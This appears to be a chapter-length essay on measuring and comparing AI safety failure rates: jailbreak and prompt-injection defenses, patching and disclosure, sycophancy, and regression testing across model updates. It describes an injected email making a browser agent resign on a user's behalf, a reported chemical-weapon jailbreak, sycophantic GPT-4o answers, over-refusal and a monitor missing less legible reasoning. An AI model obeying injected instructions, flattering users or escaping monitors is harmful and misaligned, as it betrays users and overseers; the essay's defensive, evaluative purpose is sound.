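Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", rejects the idea that a defense against it is worthwhile because it works 99% of the time. He compares it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an input such as a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterized queries, which keep the user's text separate from the commands. A programmer who forgets to use one can restore full protection by adding it. Willison argues that no online database would be safe if this defense worked only 99% of the time. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he also dismisses products that claim to catch 95% of attacks.

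Language models may not have an equivalent fix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a database treats commands and data differently, but a language model only predicts the next token from everything it has read. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in an email, but nothing in its design forces it to. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

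OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) and said it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company aims to keep making attacks more expensive. Anthropic similarly wants to make jailbreaks "either narrow ... or very expensive to produce", as quoted in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

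OpenAI and David C disagree mostly about what to do in the meantime. OpenAI offers an agent that can read email from strangers and send messages from the user's account, and suggests precautions such as logging the agent out of websites it doesn't need. David C would restrict the agent in ways that don't depend on the model. For example, he likes the suggestion that a model reading someone's email should have no more power than the sender. The injection might still work, but the attacker would gain little. He says a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

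Willison is right about defenses that an attacker can test without limit, but some good security works less than 100% of the time. A thief has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a four-digit bank PIN with one guess, the same as the chance of a harmful answer in the worked case. PINs still work fairly well because the machine keeps the card after a few wrong guesses and guessing one person's PIN doesn't reveal anyone else's. A jailbreak usually has neither limit, since the attacker can often start another conversation and the same prompt works for other people.

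### How security engineers measure effort

When engineers can't make an attack impossible, they often state how much work it would take.

Cryptographers measure a system's security in bits. A system with *n* bits would take about 2ⁿ steps to break with the best known attack, so each extra bit doubles the work. At 128 bits, a common standard, a computer trying a trillion keys a second would need about 10 billion billion years to try them all. By the same measure, a model that fails once in 10,000 attempts has about 13 bits, and one that fails once in a million has about 20.

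Bits would be a misleading measure for models. They describe the best known attack, and cryptographers' estimates sometimes fall even after decades of searching for better ones. Breaking SHA-1, once a widely used way of fingerprinting files, was supposed to take about 2⁸⁰ steps, but in 2017 researchers did it in about 2⁶³, or about 130,000 times fewer. Jailbreaking is much younger, and one clever idea could take a model from 20 bits to almost none. A jailbreak can also work for anyone who copies it, whereas stealing one person's encryption key doesn't unlock everyone else's messages.

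Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security, uses a points system for attack potential. Evaluators add up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, and equipment an attack requires, and for how hard it is to get access to the product. An attack that takes a day or less scores no points for time, and one that needs an expert scores six points for expertise. Attacks that score below ten in total are in the easiest category.

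This could work for models with some changes, including finer steps at the low end of the scale. The UK AI Security Institute's 10-minute and seven-hour jailbreaks would both score six points if a single expert did each with public information and ordinary access. An attack under those conditions would have to take more than two weeks to leave the easiest category.

It would also need to separate finding an attack from repeating it. Smart card evaluators already score the two separately and then add the scores. For a model, it would be better to keep the scores separate, because an expert might need three months to find a jailbreak that a novice can repeat in three minutes. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK institute's work, Davies says his team broke the first model in about 10 minutes because it used a public attack it already knew. The 10 minutes therefore measure the time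 needed to copy an attack, while the seven hours spent on the second model include the search for one.

Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks comes close to making this separation. It scores how easily an attacker can obtain a technique separately from how much effort the technique takes to use. A technique that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted researcher is keeping secret, scores zero for ease of discovery, and one that is already public gets the maximum. A leak can therefore make a jailbreak more severe even though the model hasn't changed. But the scale rates individual jailbreaks, so a buyer couldn't use it to compare two models in which nobody has found a jailbreak yet.

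Safes are rated by how long they resist attack. In the United States, a safe rated TL-15 has withstood professional testers with common hand and power tools for 15 minutes, and a TL-30 safe has withstood them for 30. Only the time the testers spend working on the safe counts. Fifteen minutes can be long enough for the police to respond to an alarm.

A time rating would be useful for a model if the developer could also detect attacks in progress. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine their attacks, so failed attempts can reveal them. If finding a jailbreak takes seven hours of failed attempts and the developer suspends suspicious accounts within one hour, many attackers will never finish. But an attacker who practices on a model with no monitoring can arrive with a finished exploit. Safes are different, because a burglar who has opened one TL-15 safe still has to spend time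 cutting into the next.

Combining the last two ratings would probably work best. A developer could publish how long people with stated skills and tools take to find an exploit, how long a novice takes to reuse it, and how quickly the developer notices each.

### How well patching works

A developer can also limit the damage by patching quickly, and there is some good evidence that this helps. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested the approach by giving defenders one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model wrote about 1,000 similar jailbreaks for each strategy, and these were used to train a filter that screens requests. The filter cut the average success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%, and that of modified versions by 93.6%, with hardly any increase in the number of harmless requests blocked.

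In the worked case, a patch this good would cut harmful answers from 270 a day to about one if people kept using the exploit as published, or to about 17 if they modified it. Seventeen a day is still 170 times the number of ordinary failures.

Without the extra examples, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time on average after the training, compared with about 1.3% with them. A developer that trains its filter on only the one prompt it saw will get a much weaker patch.

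Peng and colleagues tested GPT-4o and two smaller models, all now old, and assumed that the developer could recognize a harmful answer after sending it. They didn't test attacks designed with knowledge of the defense. They warn that rapid patching isn't enough when a single answer can do great harm, because the patch comes after the answer. Rapid patching is therefore much better suited to misuse such as phishing emails than to weapons.

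OpenAI also uses automated attackers to find exploits before outsiders do. The one that targets its browser agent had access to the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see. In one attack, a malicious email told the agent to send the user's resignation to their boss. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent resigned on their behalf. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks of this type and released it to all users. This shows that a company can find some exploits before outsiders do, but OpenAI didn't report how much harder the new version was to hijack.

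There is no agreed standard for how quickly a jailbreak should be patched. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, writes that the US government restricted Fable 5 after Anthropic did not immediately fix the reported jailbreak. Anthropic announced a new classifier 18 days after the order. It has since promised to start deploying defenses as soon as it confirms the most severe kind of jailbreak, and said it was setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

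### Reporting an exploit

A developer can't patch an exploit that it doesn't know about. Software companies have long used coordinated disclosure to solve this problem. A researcher reports a flaw privately, the company gets a limited time to fix it, and the researcher can then publish. Since 1988, an organization called CERT/CC has passed such reports to all the companies whose products are affected.

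Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that AI has nothing comparable. In August 2026, they found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered specific routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies ran bug bounties that paid outsiders for finding jailbreaks involving weapons, such as biological weapons. But researchers had to be accepted into the programs and sign agreements that could stop them from ever discussing what they found.

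Reports made outside those programs may not be acted on. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. Google takes reports through buttons in its products, and says disclosure programs are the wrong approach because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can block whole classes of jailbreak after seeing a few examples, which fits the results of Peng and colleagues.

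Keeping an exploit secret until a patch is ready is sensible, because publishing it brings in the 300 users a day. The secrecy agreements are harder to defend when an exploit works on several companies' models, because they don't clearly allow the researcher to warn the other companies. In the worked case, an exploit that works on four models leads to 5,400 harmful answers if all four companies patch after five days. If the first company takes five days and the other three take 30, the total is about 25,700.

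Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 fixes much of this. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. But the program doesn't pay, and it doesn't cover weapons.

There is little public evidence on whether bounties find exploits before criminals do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a central clearinghouse to publish how many jailbreaks people report, how severe they are and how long each developer takes to fix them. Both have an interest in the outcome, since one reports jailbreaks and the other's organization tests for them, but the statistics would help anyone choosing a model.

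### What average rates can still show

Most users never attack a model, and the average failure rate is often the right measure of their risk. Someone who asks how much of a medicine to take is no more likely to get a wrong answer because another person used a jailbreak to get help with weapons.

This defense of average rates doesn't work for prompt injection, where the victims aren't the attackers. If 10,000 agents a day read a popular web page, and an attacker hides a single injection there that works 2% of the time, it will hijack about 200 agents a day.

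Small obstacles do discourage many attackers. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Willison describes a public challenge to extract secrets by emailing an assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The assistant's instructions included a short list of rules, such as never revealing passwords in response to an email. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts.

The challenge is better evidence about casual attackers than about determined ones, because a persistent automated attacker succeeded in most of Anthropic's computer-use scenarios against the same model. By the rule of three, even 6,000 independent failed attacks would be compatible with a success rate of 1 in 2,000. At that rate, a spammer who sent such emails to a million assistants like this one could still hijack up to 500 of them.

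Attackers who meet obstacles may also switch to another model. Someone who can't afford to break Fable 5 could have broken Grok 4.5 for $58. Almost any model can write a phishing email, so the public's protection against phishing depends largely on the easiest one to break. The strongest model's defenses matter most for tasks that only it can do.

Average rates can also help compare models. Across the ten combinations of model and subject for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Timm and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.93 between the success rates of random and expert attacks. The expert mostly exploited the same weak points more successfully, so random attacks were a good guide to where a skilled attacker would succeed. But the correlation comes from only two models, and the test couldn't rank Fable 5 against Sol because neither had a universal jailbreak.

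Models' rankings can also change with the test. Opus 5 had the lowest rate in Anthropic's comparison on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, but The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent worked 3.7% of the time without added safeguards, compared with 0.93% for Sonnet 5. The most useful ranking for a buyer is the one for the product they plan to use.

Average failure rates are most informative for honesty and sycophancy, because most people who get a false or flattering answer weren't trying to get one. People also have much less reason to share an exploit for these failures. For example, a prompt that makes a model praise any business plan is of little use to someone who knows it does that.

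Some users seek these failures without thinking of it as an attack. Suppose a person asks whether they were right to cut off their sister, dislikes the answer, and regenerates it until the model agrees. Anthropic measured a sycophancy rate of 9% in guidance conversations. If each answer independently has a 9% chance of being sycophantic, the person has a 38% chance of getting the answer they want within five tries and a 61% chance within ten.

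As with jailbreaks, the result depends on how the failures cluster. If the model flatters people 90% of the time on one question in ten and never on the rest, its average is still 9%, but asking each question five times gets a flattering answer on only about 10% of questions. An assessor can tell this model from one whose failures are spread evenly by asking each question five times in fresh conversations and reporting, alongside the average, the share of questions that got at least one flattering answer.

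The person in this example hasn't found anything that would help other people get flattering answers. But they can send their sister a screenshot of the one answer that took their side, and she will have no way of knowing about the others.

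## Checking that a behavior survives model updates

A failure rate measured before a model update is only a guess about the updated model's rate, and it can be a bad guess even if the update had nothing to do with safety.

### What an update can change

A developer can train a new model from scratch, or train the existing one further on new examples or with new reward signals (scores that make training favor some answers over others). Either way, developers can't shield the parts of the model responsible for refusals or honesty from these changes, so training it to be warmer can also make it more likely to agree with false claims. Customers can cause similar changes by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on their own data. A shop that fine-tunes a model on friendly sales conversations may also make it more willing to endorse a bad idea.

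The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message, can change the model's behavior without any training. Claude Opus 5's lower failure rate with the claude.ai instructions may be an example. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional users, names differences between the chat product and the API as a major challenge for such audits. An assessor should therefore test the product people will use, and test it again when its system prompt changes.

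In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) traced how training changes sycophancy. They tested 741 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, from 30 lines of open models. As in Huang and Zhang's experiment, they measured how much more often a checkpoint dropped its supposed verdict on a short moral story when a user disagreed than when the user made a neutral comment.

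Most of the models already gave in to users before post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model how to behave. Post-training made some models give in more often and others less often, with a median change of 11 percentage points. Two versions of OLMo-3 7B came from the same base model, but one became less likely to give in and the other more likely.

Models from the same base also gave in on different stories. For Tülu-3 70B, Huang and Cai used an earlier checkpoint to predict the stories on which the finished model would give in most. The predictions were right 90% of the time when the checkpoint came from the previous stage of the same model's training, but only 50% when it came from a sibling model trained by another route. A list of a model's weak points is therefore probably still useful after a light update, but a developer that repeats all of post-training should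 search for weak points again, even if the average failure rate hasn't changed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that it also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder.

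The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how two harmless changes can do this. Suppose training compares two answers to a mediocre business plan. Honest criticism scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while unearned praise scores 0.55 and 0.9. User feedback starts with 20% of the total weight, and two separate changes each add ten percentage points.

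| Weight on user feedback | Score for honest criticism | Score for unearned praise |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (before the update) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 30% (either change alone) | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 40% (both changes) | 0.64 | 0.69 |

A developer that tested each change alone would find both times that training favors honest criticism over praise. Only a test of the two changes together would show that training now favors praise.

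OpenAI did test the combined update, in several ways:

- **Fixed test sets.** The model generally did well on tests of skills such as math and coding, and on tests of its personality and behavior.
- **A trial with users.** A small number of people tried the new version and seemed to like it.
- **Safety tests.** The tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. They also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide, but OpenAI mainly used its tests of hallucination and deception to track progress.
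- **Expert testers.** Some of the staff who talk to each new model before release said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems. The test results were good, but a few people felt vaguely uneasy about the update. The company released it anyway because users had liked it.

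Cheng and colleagues found that people tend to like sycophancy, so the users' approval was poor evidence. OpenAI had also just trained the model on users' ratings, and its trials with users rely partly on the same kind of rating. If a training signal rewards the wrong thing, the resulting model will tend to pass a release test based on that signal.

OpenAI monitored the new version over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update had been fully live for roughly four days. At the volume ChatGPT reached a few months later, four days of use would be about 10 billion messages.

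OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second, the company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a release, even when the only evidence is people's impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even subtle updates, since it had not announced this one in advance. These changes are sensible, but neither post gives a sycophancy rate for the old or new version, so outsiders can't tell how large the regression was.

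### Changes in ChatGPT in 2023

Researchers had already shown that ChatGPT's behavior could change a lot between versions. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eight kinds of task. In the best-known task, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half of the numbers were. The table shows how often each version was right.

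| | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, told to think step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4, asked only for the answer | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5, told to think step by step | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5, asked only for the answer | 50.5% | 60.4% |

In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou called it an oversimplification to ask whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, as some headlines did. GPT-3.5's improvement on the same questions supports him. *ChatGPT Ain’t What It Used to Be* also notes that the study covered a limited selection of tasks.

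GPT-4's 33-point drop in accuracy is weak evidence that it lost mathematical ability. The June version usually did not follow the instruction to think step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. It also labeled nearly every number composite, which scores about 50% when half the numbers are prime. When the prompt left out the instruction, accuracy fell by only about nine points between versions. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from a changed response to that one instruction, and another prompt might have recovered much of it.

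The coding test has a similar weakness. It counted an answer as a success only if the code ran exactly as the model wrote it, so correct code with extra formatting around it could fail. Still, a company whose software relied on the old format would have had a real problem, even if GPT-4 could still write correct code.

The same distinction matters for safety. If a model starts giving harmful answers after an update, it doesn't much help users that a different prompt would have made it refuse. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 became less willing to answer sensitive questions between March and June, which could mean better refusals, more over-refusal or both.

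An average can also hide how many individual answers have changed. On a second math task, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 30.6% to 48.2%, but 77.2% of its final answers were different.

### Uneven progress in newer models

Later models haven't improved steadily either. Anthropic measured over-refusal rates of 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.23% for Claude Opus 4.5. A customer who switched from Sonnet to Opus could expect unnecessary refusals to rise from about five to about 23 per 10,000 harmless requests like those in the test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 also reported mixed changes from one version to the next.

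Resistance to attack can also decline after an update. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* ran two kinds of attack on all three of its Claude models, with a combined success rate of 5.76% against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against the newer Fable 5.1. The attacks on Fable 5.1 used a different attacker model, which may explain part of its higher rate. The weak points also changed. Opus 4.8 complied more often with technical requests such as writing ransomware, Fable 5.1 complied more often with requests involving psychological manipulation, and Fable 5 was the worst of the three on misinformation.

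Over a longer period, many known weaknesses have faded. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) reports repeats of the tests behind 50 widely cited findings, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Queen and Zou fitted a trend to each result and compared the trend's level in September 2026 with the original effect.

| Verdict | Share of the 50 findings |
|---|---|
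| Expired (a fifth or less of the original effect remains) | 44% |
| Weakened | 34% |
| Persists | 16% |
| Strengthened | 6% |

Models have become much better at citing real sources, for example. In a 2023 study, 55% of ChatGPT's citations were fake. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely invented a citation.

UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* reports mixed changes in sycophancy. Six of the 11 findings on sycophancy and deception no longer held, and models have largely stopped abandoning correct answers when someone challenges them. But modern models more often give praise that follows the user's stated preference. An assessor who tested only how models respond to challenges would wrongly conclude that sycophancy was disappearing.

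An expired finding can still describe a serious problem. If a model originally gave in to 40% of challenges, the finding would expire once the rate fell to 8%, which is far too high for most of the targets calculated earlier. The verdicts also describe a trend across models, so an individual model may still have a weakness whose finding has expired. Famous findings tend to have unusually large original effects, so some fading is likely even without real improvement.

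A lower failure rate doesn't guarantee fewer failures, because usage can grow faster than the rate falls. According to UA.News, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University told Nature that fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including old ones.

The study is a preprint and has not gone through peer review. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, argues that months of review would probably have made its results stale. His example is a journal article from April 2026 that drew conclusions about generative AI from tests of GPT-4o, by then a two-year-old model. A buyer has to weigh the risk that a recent test contains mistakes a reviewer would catch against the risk that a reviewed test describes a model nobody uses anymore.

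### Frozen tests and fresh tests

To find out whether an update changed a behavior, a developer should run the same test set on the old and new versions, with the same settings and judge. If anything besides the model changes, the developer can't tell whether the update caused a different result.

Developers should also test the two versions at about the same time. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for checking whether models can spot invented citations, tested two Anthropic models in May and again in September 2026, with the same model names, prompts and settings. One model led by 0.3 percentage points in May, and the other led by the same margin in September. Chance could easily produce such a reversal on a test of 1,119 citations, so it doesn't prove that either model changed. Still, a developer who compares a new version's score with one the old version got months earlier may be measuring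 something other than the update.

A frozen test becomes less informative as developers train models to do well on it. The developer should keep its prompts out of the training data, write fresh prompts for each update, and test both the old and new versions on both sets. If the old version fails on 4% of each set, while the new one fails on 1% of the frozen set and 4% of the fresh set, the new version has probably learned to handle the frozen prompts without improving on the behavior in general.

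The frozen set should include every exploit the developer has patched, because an update can reopen one. The fresh tests should include anything that worries human testers. When its testers felt uneasy about GPT-4o, OpenAI could have run a few hundred paired prompts on both versions and measured the difference before the release.

### How many trials a comparison needs

Comparing two low failure rates takes far more trials than most people expect. The number for each version is roughly:

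n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the old failure rate and p₂ is the new one. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real change from p₁ to p₂. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, the formula gives about 7.84 × 0.003 / 0.000001, or 23,500 trials per version.

| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Trials per version |
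|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.05% | 0.23% | 6,800 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 78,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 235,000 |
| 2.7 in a million | 5.4 in a million | 8.7 million |

These are independent trials, so 100 answers to the same prompt count for much less than 100.

Testing both versions on the same prompts can make the test more sensitive. Suppose the old version fails on 60 of 10,000 prompts and the new one on 80. If the versions were tested on separate sets of prompts, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. But if they were tested on the same prompts and both failed on 50 of them, the old version failed alone on 10 and the new one failed alone on 30. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 0.2% of the time. The gain is smaller when failures are mostly random, because the two versions will seldom fail on the same prompts.

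If a small test finds no significant rise in failures, a developer can easily conclude wrongly that there was none. If an update raised the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, a test with 3,000 trials per version would produce about three failures in the old version and six in the new one, and would have less than a one in five chance of detecting the rise. A developer who releases every update unless the test finds a significant rise can therefore pass almost anything by running a small enough test.

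A better rule is to set a margin in advance, the largest increase in failure rate the developer will accept, and release the update only if the test rules out a larger one. If both versions have a true failure rate of 0.1% and the margin is 0.1 percentage points, the developer needs about 12,400 trials per version for an 80% chance of passing. Halving the margin quadruples that to about 49,400. A small test usually blocks the update under this rule, so the developer has a reason to run a large one.

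The margin should limit increases in the failure rate over the last version that met the target, as well as over the previous version. If each update is compared only with the previous version and may add 0.05 percentage points, a failure rate that starts at 0.1% can reach 0.6% after ten updates without exceeding the margin.

### Testing many behaviors at once

Developers usually check many behaviors before a release. If an update changes none of 50 behaviors and the developer tests each at the 5% level, the developer will get 2.5 false alarms on average. The chance of at least one is about 92% if the tests are independent. Investigating false alarms wastes effort, and a developer that gets used to them may dismiss an alarm caused by a real change.

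One solution is to test each behavior at the stricter 0.1% significance level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. But detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2% then takes about 51,000 trials per version instead of 23,500.

Retesting usually takes less work. If the developer repeats each test that raised an alarm, using fresh prompts, the average number of false alarms falls from 2.5 to about 0.13. A real doubling of the failure rate must now raise an alarm in both tests to be caught, so with two tests of the same size the chance of catching it falls from 80% to 64%. Making the second test twice as large brings this back to about 78%, and only the few behaviors that raised an alarm need the larger test. For the most serious behaviors, the release should wait until the retest is finished.

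In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 severe flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. If the two models were equally likely to receive a severe flag, a gap at least this large would occur about once in 4,000 comparisons. Even if OpenAI had made 50 comparisons and reported only the most striking one, such a gap would still be unlikely to arise by chance. The size of the improvement is much less certain, since the 95% range for the 53% reduction runs from about 30% to 69%.

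This calculation accounts only for chance. The monitor may also have missed more of Astra's misbehavior because Astra's reasoning reveals less. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's severe misbehavior but only 42% of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved equally often. I think a difference that large is unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the improvement. A developer can check by having people review a sample of each model's actions without relying on its reasoning.

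### Staged release and rollback

Tests before release can't cover everything, so a developer should give an update to a small share of users first and compare them with a similar group who still have the old version.

If 1% of users on a service with 2.5 billion messages a day have the update, they send about 25 million of those messages. If one message in 1,000 gives the model an opportunity to fail at some behavior, the group provides 25,000 opportunities a day, enough to detect a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2% in about a day. That rise would cause about 25 extra failures a day in the group, compared with 2,500 if everyone had the update.

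The developer should write down in advance what will trigger a rollback. In this example, the group would have about 25 failures a day if the failure rate is unchanged and about 50 if it has doubled. A rule to roll back at 38 or more failures in a day would trigger by mistake on about one day in 100, and would catch a doubling within a day about 97% of the time. People would first need to confirm the failures, to remove the judge's false alarms.

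A staged release helps only if the developer measures the behavior in question. OpenAI first gave its GPT-4o update to a small group of users, but it measured whether they liked the answers. Some harms, such as a person coming to depend on a model's approval, also take more than a day to appear.

Live traffic is also much too slow for detecting changes in the rarest and most serious failures. Even if the new version received every request in the weapons example, collecting the 8.7 million trials needed to detect that the failure rate had doubled from its target would take more than two years. The developer has to find regressions in these behaviors before release, by applying rare-event estimates and attack tests to both versions.

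A rollback works only if the old version is still ready to run, and it can undo the update's fixes. If the update closed a jailbreak that people are using, rolling back reopens it. The developer may then do better to keep the update and add a filter or change the system prompt, but either change needs its own test.

### Why old and new system cards are hard to compare

Buyers and regulators usually can't run these tests themselves, so they compare the rates in successive system cards. Anthropic's reported over-refusal rate rose from 0.23% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.35% for Opus 4.8, then fell to 0.09% for Opus 5. The fall is informative because Anthropic gave Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 the same tests. The test prompts may have changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8, so the rise may not reflect a change in the models' behavior.

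Developers may change a test because it has become too easy, its prompts have leaked into training data, or a better judge is available. But a change in the test can look like a change in the model. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 1%. With a judge that catches 60% of failures and raises no false alarms, the measured rate will be 0.6%. If the developer switches to a judge that catches 95%, the measured rate rises by more than half, to 0.95%, even though the model hasn't changed.

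The usual remedy is to run the new test on the previous model as well and publish both results. Readers can then compare consecutive models, but linking several of these comparisons can mislead them. If model B beats model A on one test, and model C beats B on a later, harder one, C may still be worse than A at whatever the first test measured.

Outsiders often can't fill in the missing comparisons, because developers retire old models. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) names 15 models, and by August 17, 2026, its authors could no longer query ten of them. The paper recommends putting a date on any ranking of models.

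An assessor can prepare for a change of judge by saving every answer the old model gives, along with the prompts and settings. When a better judge becomes available, the assessor can use it to grade both the saved answers and the new model's answers. This works even after the old model is gone, but the saved answers can't show how that model would have handled a new prompt. Finding that out requires access to the old model, which is a good reason for regulators to ask developers to keep retired versions available for testing.
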